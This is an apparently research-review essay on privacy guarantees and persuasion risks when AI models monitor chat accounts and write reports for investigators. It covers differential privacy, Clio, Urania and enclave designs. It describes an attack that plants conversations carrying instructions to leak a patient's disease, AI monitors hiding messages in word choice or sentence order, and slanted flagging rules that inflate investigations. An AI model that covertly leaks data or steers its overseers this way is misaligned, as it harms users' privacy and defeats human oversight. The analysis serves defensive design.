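A budget that counts the worst-case leakage in advance avoids a problem with measuring the leakage from each actual output and stopping when it gets too high. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) shows that the usual measures can mislead a tracker that works this way. In one of its examples, a secret has three possible values with probabilities of 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16, and an output rules out the most likely one. The attacker has learned something, but their uncertainty by Shannon's measure rises from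 0.67 bits to 1 bit, so the tracker records negative leakage.

### Why differential privacy hides the people a monitor looks for

The alphabet bound allows a "yes" to make the investigator certain as long as that answer is rare, but differential privacy doesn't, because it limits what each output can reveal. For a program that processes one person's record, Zarrabian and Sadeghi give the corresponding capacity as the logarithm of the largest ratio between the probabilities that two different records produce the same output. This *local* form of differential privacy is too strict for an alert to be useful.

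Let D contain a dangerous user's messages in account 417,203, and let D′ contain an innocent user's messages there instead. All other accounts are the same. The two databases differ in one person, so the definition applies to the output "alert on account 417,203":

Pr[alert | dangerous] ≤ e^ε × Pr[alert | innocent].

This holds for every pair of dangerous and innocent records, so it also holds for the averages:

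detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate.

If the company accepts false alarms on 0.1 per cent of innocent accounts, the limits are:

| Epsilon | Largest change in the odds about a person | Highest possible detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.65 times | 0.16 per cent |
| 1 | 2.72 times | 0.27 per cent |
| 3 | 20 times | 2.0 per cent |
| 5 | 148 times | 15 per cent |
| 6.8 | 900 times | 90 per cent |

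Suppose 100 of the million account holders are dangerous. At epsilon 1, the monitor would raise about 1,000 false alarms and would most likely find none of the 100. A better model wouldn't help, because the limit applies even if the model behind the monitor classifies every account holder correctly. To find 90 per cent of the dangerous account holders, the company would need an epsilon of about 6.8, which guarantees very little privacy.

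Another program from Soares and colleagues shows the conflict on a small scale. It reports the true answer to a yes-or-no question with probability 2/3 and the wrong answer otherwise. Someone who thought both answers equally likely can then guess correctly two times in three. As an alert system, it would flag two thirds of dangerous users and one third of innocent ones, which in the chat service is over 300,000 innocent people. Randomly cancelling half of the alerts would halve both rates and leave their ratio at 2.

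These limits apply to *pure* differential privacy. A common relaxation adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the definition, which raises the highest possible detection rate by δ. This barely improves detection, because δ is normally far below one in a thousand.

Differential privacy is designed to hide individuals, so this is not a flaw in the definition. Ah-Fat and Huth make a similar point about votes and auctions, where everyone expects the result to depend on each input. The company could publish its weekly number of alerts under differential privacy, but it would need a different standard for individual alerts.

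### Protecting everyone except the targets

One alternative is to release exact results about some people and apply the guarantee to everyone else. *Composing Differential Privacy and Secure Computation* (He, Flynn and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for hospitals that want to find patients who appear in both of their databases. Ordinary differential privacy would not let the hospitals learn the exact matches. *Output constrained differential privacy* does, but it requires the rest of the protocol to reveal very little about whether any particular non-matching patient is in the data.

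Their work also shows that combining a secure protocol with differential privacy can fail. Comparing every pair of records securely is slow, so earlier systems first sorted similar records into bins and compared only those. The number of comparisons revealed something about individual records. Adding differential privacy to the sorting step did not guarantee it for the whole system. He and colleagues designed protocols that do have this guarantee and are at least 100 times more efficient than comparing every pair.

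Michael Kearns, Aaron Roth and colleagues (2016) made a similar distinction for searches that look for particular people, such as terrorists or carriers of a disease. Their model divides the population into a targeted group and a protected group, and guarantees privacy only to the protected group. An algorithm searches a social network for targets and adds noise when it chooses whom to examine next. Each examination takes substantial resources but determines with certainty whether someone is a target. The algorithm publishes only the targets it finds, and this list depends very little on any one protected person's data.

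This method only partly solves the chat service's problem. Someone has to define the targeted group, and the guarantee is only as fair as that definition. The method also assumes that the examination is always correct, but the company's investigator reads messages and forms an opinion, which can be wrong. The guarantee covers only the published list, so if the monitor flags 1,000 innocent accounts, the investigator still reads their messages. If the holder of account 417,203 is a novelist whom the investigator mistakes for a threat, that person is put on the list and the guarantee doesn't protect them.

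## Written reports and what they can disclose

An alert has only two possible values, but a 200-word report on account 417,203 could be written in so many ways that its reader cannot tell why the monitor produced this version. This flexibility allows a report to give the investigator explanations that an alert cannot, but it also means that a report can disclose far more than it seems to.

### A hundred choices of words

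The limit of about 10,000 bits for a 200-word report is based on every possible string of characters, most of which are gibberish. Sensible reports alone can still carry a lot of information. Take the sentence "The user sent several messages about attacking a school." The monitor could equally well have used "wrote" for "sent", "a number of" for "several" and "describing an attack on" for "about attacking". These three choices give eight versions with the same meaning, enough to carry 3 bits. A report with two equally acceptable wordings at each of 100 places can carry 100 bits, which is five times the 20 bits needed to single out one account in a million.

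*Careless disclosure* happens when the monitor includes a revealing detail. For example, a summary might omit a user's name but mention that she is the only vet in her village. In *deliberate disclosure*, the monitor uses choices such as wording to pass on information that the report should not contain, either because someone tampered with it or because its training gave it an aim of its own. An attentive reader can notice the detail about the vet but may be unable to detect a hidden message. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) cites cryptographic research showing that hidden messages can be undetectable to any realistic observer when wording is unrestricted. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that some models can produce harmful outputs that no efficient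 filter can distinguish from harmless ones. The operator therefore can't rely on a second program to block bad reports.

### Lampson's bill

The computer scientist Butler Lampson described the underlying problem in a 1973 note on *confinement*. A customer gives confidential data to a service program, which processes the data and sends a bill to the program's owner. The owner must not learn the data, but the program could hide some of the data in the exact amount of the bill. If the last two digits can take any of 100 values without arousing suspicion, each bill can carry 6.6 bits, and a year of monthly bills can carry about 80. Such a path is called a *covert channel*.

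The best remedy is to remove the channel. In Lampson's example, the customer could write the bill, and the owner could only accept or reject it. Where that is impossible, Lampson recommended reducing the channel's capacity as far as the system's usefulness allows. The chat service has to do this because it can't ask a suspect to write the report. According to Schroeder de Witt, the one remaining guarantee in such cases is that the owner can learn at most the channel's capacity multiplied by the number of messages. If each report can carry 100 bits, the investigator could learn at most 1,000 bits from ten reports.

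Schroeder de Witt's main argument is that limiting the number of bits a system can leak does not limit the harm. Unlike an ordinary billing program, a capable AI model might have a reason to leak the most damaging fact about someone. If the recipient is also capable, both can work out from general knowledge which fact that is. The message then needs to contain only the answer, such as whether the person has a particular diagnosis, which can take a single bit. A limit on leakage supports a conclusion about harm only if the sender doesn't choose strategically, the two sides lack the shared knowledge to settle on a fact, or the channel is too small to carry even that fact.

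The paper reports no experiments, but it cites studies in which language models settled on the same choices without communicating. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that existing measures of leakage can account for an attacker's aims, as the gain functions in the previous section do. But whoever uses those measures has to specify the aims in advance, and a strategic monitor could choose different aims.

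An alert can also disclose one damaging bit of information, such as whether a user has a certain illness. But a monitor that used its alerts this way would flag the wrong people, and investigators would notice. A written report can disclose the same bit while describing the threat accurately.

### Clio and its outside tests

Some companies already have AI models summarise private conversations, though the summaries describe groups of users and not individuals. Anthropic introduced Clio in 2024 to study how people use its Claude assistant while protecting their privacy. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, who built a copy of Clio in order to attack it, describe four steps:

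1. A small model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants. Its instructions tell it to leave out identifying details.
2. A program groups similar answers and drops groups with too few conversations or users.
3. A larger model writes a title and a two-sentence description for each remaining group.
4. Another model rates the privacy of each description from 1 to 5, and the system removes any description rated 1 or 2.

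The minimum group size is a fixed rule, but the rest of the protection depends on the models' judgment, and there is no proven limit on what a description can reveal.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. The teams received only counts and descriptions of groups of conversations. This protected users but made the results harder to check, because a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories and nobody can read them to find the mistake. The researchers first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked well there failed on Claude users' conversations.

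Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that in an earlier manual check, about 3 per cent of conversations did not clearly fit their group's description. That check covered only questions about a conversation's topic. Anthropic warns that descriptions tend to emphasise the most worrying conversations in a group, so legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". In a monitoring system, this would make a group look more suspicious than the typical conversation in it.

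Anthropic also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results. They identified nobody, but they did link one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description had kept distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy violation, since the link pointed to no person or organisation, but it plans to raise the minimum group size and make descriptions less likely to repeat such phrases.

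### Planted conversations

The Imperial researchers worked only from published results. Annamalai and colleagues examined a stronger attacker, who can also add conversations to the data. They mixed 1,000 real chats from a public collection with an invented medical conversation. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to know the disease.

The attacker plants 49 conversations that resemble the patient's and include instructions to repeat the medical details. With a minimum group size of 50, a description appears only if the patient's conversation is grouped with the planted ones. The attacker can therefore use the minimum, which is meant to hide individuals, to confirm that the patient's conversation is in the group.

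Annamalai and colleagues repeated this for 100 invented patients. When Claude models ran the system, the attacker used the descriptions to name a disease for 17 patients and was right about all of them. With Qwen models, the attacker named a disease for 65 patients and was right 98 per cent of the time. Guessing from age, gender and symptom alone was right for 22 per cent of patients.

The attack depended on careless disclosure in the first step. Claude Haiku 3, the small model, kept the disease in 49 of its 100 answers and the gender in 53. Its instructions gave names, addresses and similar details as examples of what to omit, so it may not have treated an illness as identifying. The privacy check in the fourth step didn't help. In a further test with four families of models, where the attacker knew five symptoms, 163 descriptions revealed a disease. The checking model flagged none of them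 and gave the top rating to more than half, often because they contained no names.

The attack is much harder in a larger dataset. With Claude models and five known symptoms, it succeeded for 26 of 100 patients in a dataset of 1,000 conversations, and for 2 of 100 in a dataset of 100,000. Anthropic considers planting conversations possible, but thinks the effort would be far out of proportion to the reward. An attacker would not know which question a study asks or which weeks it covers, and the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious users already automate huge numbers of conversations, and that an outside researcher's acquaintances might know the study's design. Kairouz, one of Annamalai's colleagues on the paper, works at Google and helped develop the two Google systems described below, so he has an interest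 in the comparison.

Anthropic's reply seems fairly strong for occasional research studies. It would be weaker for a monitor that continuously processes every account, because the attacker would face no random sampling and wouldn't have to guess the dates.

### Urania's proof and its price

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Google that produces similar descriptions with a guarantee of differential privacy. The system also starts by using a model to summarise each conversation, but it adds random noise when it forms the groups and again when it measures their size. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes each group's description from the most frequent keywords alone.

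The proof holds however badly the models perform. A planted instruction might make a model choose absurd keywords, but the model can choose only five, and only from the list. The model that writes the description is never given a conversation. Privacy therefore depends on the noise and the limits on each conversation's influence, and the models' choices affect only how useful the descriptions are.

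The total epsilon is the sum of the epsilons of the separate steps. Liu and colleagues compared the topics in Urania's descriptions with those from a simplified version of Clio and asked a language model which description fitted a conversation better.

| Total epsilon | Topics that Urania kept | Comparisons in which the judge preferred Urania |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 72 per cent | 62 per cent |
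| 14 | 46 per cent | 65 per cent |
| 8 | 27 per cent | 69 per cent |
| 5 | 8 per cent | 64 per cent |

At epsilon 5, Urania loses more than nine tenths of the topics, and a result can still change the odds that a particular conversation was in the data by a factor of up to 148. At epsilon 17, it keeps most topics, but the factor rises to about 24 million, so the proof guarantees almost no privacy. The guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so it is weaker for someone who has many.

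The judge's preference for Urania is poor evidence that its descriptions are useful. When a model scored the descriptions separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio filed this under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would notice the loss of detail more than the model did.

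Their privacy test checked whether an observer could tell if one sensitive conversation was among 100. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the observer scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. Both scores are close to guessing, but the observer planted nothing in the data. Annamalai and colleagues used a stronger attack and extracted far more from their copy of Clio, so a low score in the weaker test is little evidence that either system would withstand a determined attacker.

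They also tried their attack on Urania. At epsilon 25, between 15 and 51 per cent of the diseases the attack named were correct, depending on the models, compared with 100 per cent for Clio in the same test. At epsilon 50, the range was 58 to 100 per cent. The noise can therefore protect people in practice even at settings where the mathematical guarantee is very weak.

Google has since used Urania to study how people generate and edit images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) overstates the privacy guarantee when it claims that the published results provably reveal nothing about any individual conversation. Differential privacy only limits what the results reveal.

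### Counting answers inside a secure enclave

Another Google system uses no written descriptions. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google uses the system to learn what people record with the Recorder app on Pixel phones.

1. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a list of the programs that may process it.
2. A key service releases the decryption key only to those programs, and only inside a *secure enclave*, a protected area of a processor that can prove which software it is running.
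3. A small Gemma model in the enclave assigns the transcript to a category, such as business meetings or notes to self.
4. A program counts the transcripts in each category and adds noise. Only the noisy counts leave the enclave.

Lagzdin and Ramage's example uses an epsilon of 1, much stricter than any of Urania's settings. Counts over thousands of recordings need little noise to meet that standard. Differential privacy applies to the counts, and the hardware provides evidence that the approved programs ran. Whether a transcript is in the right category depends on how accurately Gemma classifies it, and the announcement gives no accuracy figures.

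According to *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), the enclave also doesn't yet prevent leaks through the timing of programs or the length of encrypted data, and its security depends on the hardware manufacturer not colluding with Google. The technical paper applies the guarantee to each upload, while the announcement describes it as covering each user. The two are the same only if each person contributes one upload.

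The rules attached to a transcript fix the counting program and the value of epsilon, but not the question the model answers. Cheu and colleagues leave the question out because the guarantee holds for any question. Google could therefore switch from asking the model what a recording is about to asking whether the speaker sounds ill. The guarantee would still protect individuals equally well, but people who agreed to help improve an app might object to the new question.

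### Templates and fixed wording

Adding noise after the model has run works well for statistics, but not for reports on individual accounts. For those reports, the operator has to restrict what the monitor can write.

A *template* replaces prose with a few fields, each with a fixed list of answers. Eight kinds of threat, four kinds of target, four time frames and four levels of detail make 512 combinations, or 9 bits. Longer lists can let a report disclose much more. Annamalai and colleagues describe an OpenAI system for studying ChatGPT use that has five classifiers with up to 333 labels each. A full set of labels could contain almost 42 bits about one conversation. OpenAI publishes only totals over at least 100 users.

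A template prevents the monitor from telling the investigator anything the template's designer did not foresee. If no field allows for fiction, the monitor can't report that the violent messages from account 417,203 look like a draft of a novel. Every field also needs an option such as "unclear" because, as Anthropic says of its own system, a model that has to give an answer will give one even when the conversation offers no basis for it.

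With *canonical wording*, the operator writes one approved sentence for each possible finding. The monitor selects findings by number, and a simple program inserts the matching sentences. The report reads as prose, but the monitor can't hide a message in its choice of synonyms. Ten possible findings, each present or absent, give 1,024 combinations, so the selection can carry at most 10 bits. The program must also fix the order of the sentences, because ten sentences can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways. A monitor that chose the order could pass on almost 22 more bits, enough to identify one account among a million.

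A monitor could still send a message by reporting false findings, but the investigator can check those against the user's messages. The main drawback is that the report can't include quotations or explanations. An investigator who reads only "The user described a specific target" may open the account to find out more, and then sees everything. Very strict limits on reports could therefore reduce privacy if they lead investigators to open more accounts.

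A second model could instead paraphrase each report, which would remove many messages hidden in word choice. Schroeder de Witt notes that this does not stop messages hidden in the meaning, such as in which incident is mentioned first. He also cites research that found simple paraphrasing significantly reduced usefulness.

If the investigator needs a report in free prose, the operator can at least limit the data the monitor can access by running it on each account separately, as with alerts. Google's system processes each upload separately and resets the model completely before the next one. A report on account 417,203 could still reveal anything in that account, but an investigator who opens the account would see that anyway.

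### A capable model as the trusted third party

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an AI model as the incorruptible third party that cryptographers imagine. In a *trusted capable model environment*, the parties give their private data to a model they all trust. The environment restricts the model's inputs and outputs, controls where information can flow, and keeps no memory of earlier cases. The proposal is meant for problems that cryptography can't yet solve efficiently enough to be practical.

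Suppose two chat companies suspect that a user of one and a user of the other are planning the same attack. Each company gives the model its user's messages, and the model may answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear". With three possible answers, the answer can reveal at most 1.6 bits of information about the messages, however the model behaves, but whether it is correct depends on the model.

One company could also change the question the model answers by adding an instruction to its user's messages, much as Annamalai and colleagues' attacker did. The instruction could tell the model to answer "yes" if the other user mentions an illness. That answer would meet every length limit and still disclose a private fact. The environment also needs to limit repeated questions, which a model without memory can't do by itself.

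*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) develops a version that runs the model in secure enclaves, with added components to protect sensitive inputs and to let several parties verify the computation. The paper compares this design with cryptographic methods and other uses of AI models, and concludes that only this design meets all six of the paper's requirements, which include confidentiality, usefulness and low overhead. Like Google's system, the design avoids much of the overhead of cryptography by relying on trust in hardware.

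The companies also give up any explanation, since a "yes" doesn't show which messages matched or how confident the model was. If they let the model write out its reasons, the output becomes free text again, which can disclose information through carelessness or on purpose.

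## How a correctly computed output can steer a decision

Limits on leakage restrict what an investigator can learn from a monitor's output, but not how that output affects the investigator's decisions. The monitor's designer may care a great deal about those decisions. A vendor that charges per investigation wants more of them, while a company that fears bad publicity may want fewer. Economists have calculated how much such a designer can influence a perfectly rational reader's decisions without making any false statements.

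### How 300 threats become 600 investigations

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants the right verdict. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run but must report the results honestly.

The same model applies to a monitor. Suppose the chat service has referred 1,000 accounts for review, and everyone knows that 300 of the holders are dangerous. The investigator opens a case if the chance that the holder is dangerous is at least 50 per cent. The operator chooses the monitor's rule and wants as many cases opened as possible. Assume that the monitor can tell dangerous holders from harmless ones without error.

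| The monitor flags | Accounts flagged | Dangerous share of flagged accounts | Cases opened | Wrong decisions by the investigator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | – | 0 | 300 |
| All dangerous accounts | 300 | 100 per cent | 300 | 0 |
| All dangerous accounts and three in seven harmless ones | 600 | 50 per cent | 600 | 300 |
| Everybody | 1,000 | 30 per cent | 0 | 300 |

The third rule leads to twice as many investigations as an honest monitor would. The investigator is not deceived, because they know the rule and that a flag means a 50 per cent chance of danger, but half of the investigations still concern harmless people.

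If the monitor flags every dangerous account and a share f of the harmless ones, the chance that a flagged holder is dangerous is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7f), which is at least 0.5 when f is at most 3/7. No other rule gets more accounts investigated, because the investigator's estimates, averaged over all accounts, must equal the initial 30 per cent. When f is 3/7, the monitor flags 60 per cent of accounts, and the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. In general, if p is the initial probability of danger and t is the probability at which the investigator acts, a designer can get at most a share p/t of the accounts investigated.

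The investigator gains nothing from the third rule. Without a monitor, they would open no cases and miss 300 dangerous people. Under the rule, they catch all 300 but also investigate 300 harmless people, so they make the same number of wrong decisions.

An operator who wants few investigations can use the same method in reverse. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 holders are dangerous, so that without a monitor the investigator would open every case. If the monitor flags only 201 of the dangerous holders, 399 of the remaining 799 are dangerous, or 49.9 per cent, and the investigator leaves all 799 alone.

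The operator has to know the investigator's threshold for acting. Robertson extends the courtroom example to a judge who is especially averse to convicting an innocent person, and the result depends on the prosecutor knowing exactly how loss-averse the judge is. If a wrongful investigation hurts the investigator twice as much as a correct decision pleases them, they investigate only when they are at least 75 per cent sure it is warranted, and the operator can get at most 400 investigations. An operator who designs flags for a threshold of 50 per cent gets no investigations if the true threshold is 55 per cent.

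### Why one bit is enough

A more detailed output would not help the operator in this case. Suppose the monitor gave scores, and the investigator opened a case at 60, 75 or 90 because each of those scores meant at least a 50 per cent chance of danger. If one flag replaced all three, the chance of danger among flagged accounts would be an average of the three chances, so it would still be at least 50 per cent and the investigator would open the same cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that whatever a designer can achieve with any set of outputs, they can also achieve with one output per action, so a choice between two actions needs only two outputs.

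The alphabet bound therefore guarantees that shrinking the output alphabet limits leakage, but not that it limits influence over a yes-or-no decision. In the worked case, the flag has zero min-entropy leakage about whether a holder is dangerous. Before the flag, the best strategy is to guess "harmless" for every holder, which is right 70 per cent of the time. Afterwards, the best guess is right for 300 of the 600 flagged accounts and all 400 of the others, which is again 70 per cent. By Shannon's measure, the flag leaks 0.28 bits. An auditor who looked only at min-entropy leakage would find nothing wrong with the monitor, even though it has started 600 investigations.

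A short alphabet does limit influence when the investigator has more options. Suppose 20 per cent of referred accounts belong to fraudsters, 15 per cent to people planning violence, 10 per cent to recruiters for extremist groups, and the rest to harmless people. The investigator passes an account to one of three specialist teams if it has at least a 50 per cent chance of belonging there. The operator wants as many referrals as possible, and can pad each of the three harmful groups with as many harmless accounts as it has members.

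| Permitted outputs | Groups the monitor flags | Accounts passed to a team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Fraud | 40 per cent |
| 3 | Fraud, violence | 70 per cent |
| 4 | Fraud, violence, extremism | 90 per cent |

An honest monitor with four outputs would lead to referrals for 45 per cent. With only two outputs, the operator gets fewer referrals, but half of them still concern harmless people.

Aybas and Turkel (2019), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, analyse problems of this kind, where the designer does best by targeting the likeliest groups first. They also prove that, in persuasion problems generally, going from k outputs to k + 1 can raise the designer's payoff by at most 2/(k − 1) of its previous value, so a twelfth output adds at most a fifth. Outputs beyond the number of actions or the number of possible states of the world, whichever is smaller, do not raise the payoff.

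Other results depend more on the problem. *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2020) shows that in symmetric problems, a designer restricted to k outputs out of n loses at most a share (n − k)/n of the payoff, or at most half when the number of outputs is halved. In some other problems the loss is large, according to *Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2016), which also proves that finding even a roughly optimal scheme is computationally hard in general. This hardness offers little protection when a monitor has four outputs, because an operator can solve such a small problem by hand.

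*Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017) calculates the most that a persuader can gain through a noisy channel. The persuader can approach this limit by linking a large number of identical problems, which a monitor that runs on each account separately cannot do. Noise also slightly weakens a single flag. If one output in ten flips at random, the operator in the worked case can get at most 540 investigations instead of 600, and the investigator misses 30 of the 300 dangerous people.

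### When a commitment helps the persuader

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the designer cannot change the rule or hide a result after seeing it. Without this commitment, the operator would be tempted to flag all 1,000 accounts. The investigator would expect this and ignore every flag, so the operator would get no investigations. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a designer who can commit in this way gains at least as much as in any other form of communication between the same two people.

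Designers commit themselves in practice in several ways. American law requires prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favours the accused. Medical researchers register a trial before they enrol patients, and schools publish their grading policies.

The operator can also use cryptography, by publishing a commitment to the monitor and proving in zero knowledge that every flag came from it. These proofs stop the operator from tampering with individual flags, but they also make the flags credible enough to act on. In the worked case, they raise the number of investigations from 0 to 600. The economic model suggests that these tools can help an operator persuade, whether or not the operator is honest, although nobody has demonstrated this with a real monitor.

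The danger depends on whether the investigator can read the rule. If the rule is a page of plain criteria, the investigator can see that it flags three in seven harmless people and refuse to use it. They lose nothing by refusing, because they make as many wrong decisions with this monitor as without one. In the economic model, the designer alone chooses the rule, and the investigator cannot bargain over it.

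A commitment to the weights of a neural network is different, because it fixes a rule that nobody can read. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) studies sellers and others who must bind themselves to rules, such as a secret reserve price. Goethe once trusted his lawyer to keep such a price for one of his poems, and the lawyer leaked it to the publisher. Under the paper's protocol, a seller commits to the rules, proves that they have certain properties, and later proves that the outcome followed from them, without relying on an intermediary or ever disclosing the rules.

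An investigator who cannot read the rule may also have false beliefs about it. Kamenica (2019) notes in a review that the theory concerns decision makers who understand how the information is generated. If the investigator doesn't understand this, the limit of p/t no longer holds. Suppose the investigator acts only when the chance of danger is at least 75 per cent, so the operator should get at most 400 investigations. If the investigator wrongly believes that the monitor flags one in ten harmless accounts, they will take a flag to mean an 81 per cent chance of danger. The operator can then flag three in seven harmless accounts and get 600 investigations.

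An attentive investigator could notice the discrepancy, because they would expect 370 flags from 1,000 accounts and see 600. If investigations reliably show who was dangerous, they would also find that half of the people they investigated were not. But if nobody knows how many dangerous people there are, 600 flags could simply mean that there were more of them than usual that month.

### What a sceptical reader can and cannot discount

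One objection is that selective reporting won't easily sway readers, because they know that an interested party leaves things out. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied senders who must tell the truth but can omit some of it. Suppose a product's quality ranges from 1 to 10, and the seller can prove its true quality. The seller of a 10 will prove it. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most a 9, so the seller of a 9 proves it too, and so on down the scale. Buyers end up assuming that a silent seller has a 1, so hiding the quality gains the seller nothing.

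This protects a reader against hidden results, but not against a slanted rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a designer who publicly chooses a rule, privately sees the result, and can withhold the result but not fake it. The outcomes are the same as when the designer must report everything. So even a perfectly sceptical investigator would open 600 cases in the worked example.

Scepticism also depends on knowing what the sender could have disclosed, which input privacy can hide. Suppose a written report on account 417,203 quotes three violent messages. An investigator who knew that the user had sent 400 messages that week would wonder about the other 397. If the whole record is sealed, the investigator may not know how many messages the user sent. And if the report doesn't mention a novel, the investigator cannot tell whether the monitor left it out or there is no novel.

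A seller whose product rates a 10 can prove its quality, but a monitor's quotations cannot prove that the account contains no message saying the violence is from a novel. Suppose 100 reports quote violent messages, and in 40 of those accounts another message shows that the violence is fiction. If the monitor always omits that message, all 100 reports look alike. Even if the investigator suspects the monitor, each account still has a 60 per cent chance of being a real threat, so the investigator opens all 100 cases, including 40 against people an honest monitor would have spared.

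This weakness is also an inference from the theory, and cryptography could partly repair it. The operator could reveal how many messages the record contains, or prove that a fixed search for signs of fiction found nothing. The investigator would then have reason to distrust any report that lacked such a proof. But a simple search can miss a message that describes a novel in unusual words.

### What wording does to real readers

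A perfectly rational reader would respond only to the odds that an output implies, but real readers also respond to its wording, so a free-form report has more influence than an alert. Christiano remarks that an AI can influence people by choosing among acceptable answers, and it can also do so by choosing how to word an answer.

The largest effect comes from a small experiment described in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, in which 70 people read either original product reviews or AI-written summaries of them. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for readers of the originals. But the researchers chose summaries that had drastically changed the tone of the reviews, for example from negative to positive.

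Such changes are unusual. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the paper behind that experiment, reports that most of the models tested changed the tone of about 15 per cent of product reviews. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less keen to buy. The experiment therefore shows how strongly a badly distorted summary can affect people, but gives little evidence about the effect of an average one. All the models were small or old by current standards.

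Xu, Dash and colleagues found a smaller effect in a larger experiment, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025). They showed 2,004 people mock search results on disputed health topics, with an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. Each kind of summary moved attitudes in its own direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the average reader of a summary leaned further in its direction than roughly 60 per cent of those who saw none.

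Only the summaries about harms significantly changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported. But the difference between the two kinds of summary was not statistically significant, so this is not enough to conclude that warnings are especially powerful, which would matter for a monitor that mostly issues them.

When people spend their own money, wording seems to matter less. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues ran a field experiment with 152,634 customers of an online car marketplace in Asia. A summary that listed only a car's strengths led to a dealer appointment in 2.70 per cent of cases, compared with 2.51 per cent for a balanced summary that also listed weaknesses. Purchases did not differ significantly between the two. Labelling the balanced summary as AI-generated raised appointments to 2.97 per cent but cut purchases from 0.10 to 0.05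 per cent. Those purchase rates are based on 70 and 38 sales, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. A label on a monitor's report might also change decisions in ways its designers don't expect.

A summary can be slanted even if nobody intends it. Quan's *Soft Deception by Design* found that AI summaries of hotel reviews were more positive than the reviews, especially for poorly rated hotels and those with few reviews. Teaching readers about AI may not protect them much, since *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) found only a weak link between prior knowledge of AI and resistance to a biased model.

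### AI against expert persuaders

Nobody had optimised the summaries in these experiments to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, that compared several groups of human persuaders with AI systems whose task was also to persuade. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

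| Human persuaders | Average shift compared with control | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

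The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written in their place.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to a similar message length and speed, which made the two equally persuasive. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The restricted AI also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when a partner's claims were false.

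In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average compared with the control group, and professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised them by 6.6 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations also raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, so a shift in someone's opinion does not reliably predict what they will do.

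### From conversations to 200-word reports

An investigator reads a report and doesn't debate with it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study with 76,977 participants, is the best evidence on this difference. Some participants read a single 200-word persuasive message, the same length as the chat service's written report. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent (2.9 points) more persuasive than its message, and one with GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent (3.6 points) more persuasive, so the messages alone must have shifted opinions by about 7 points.

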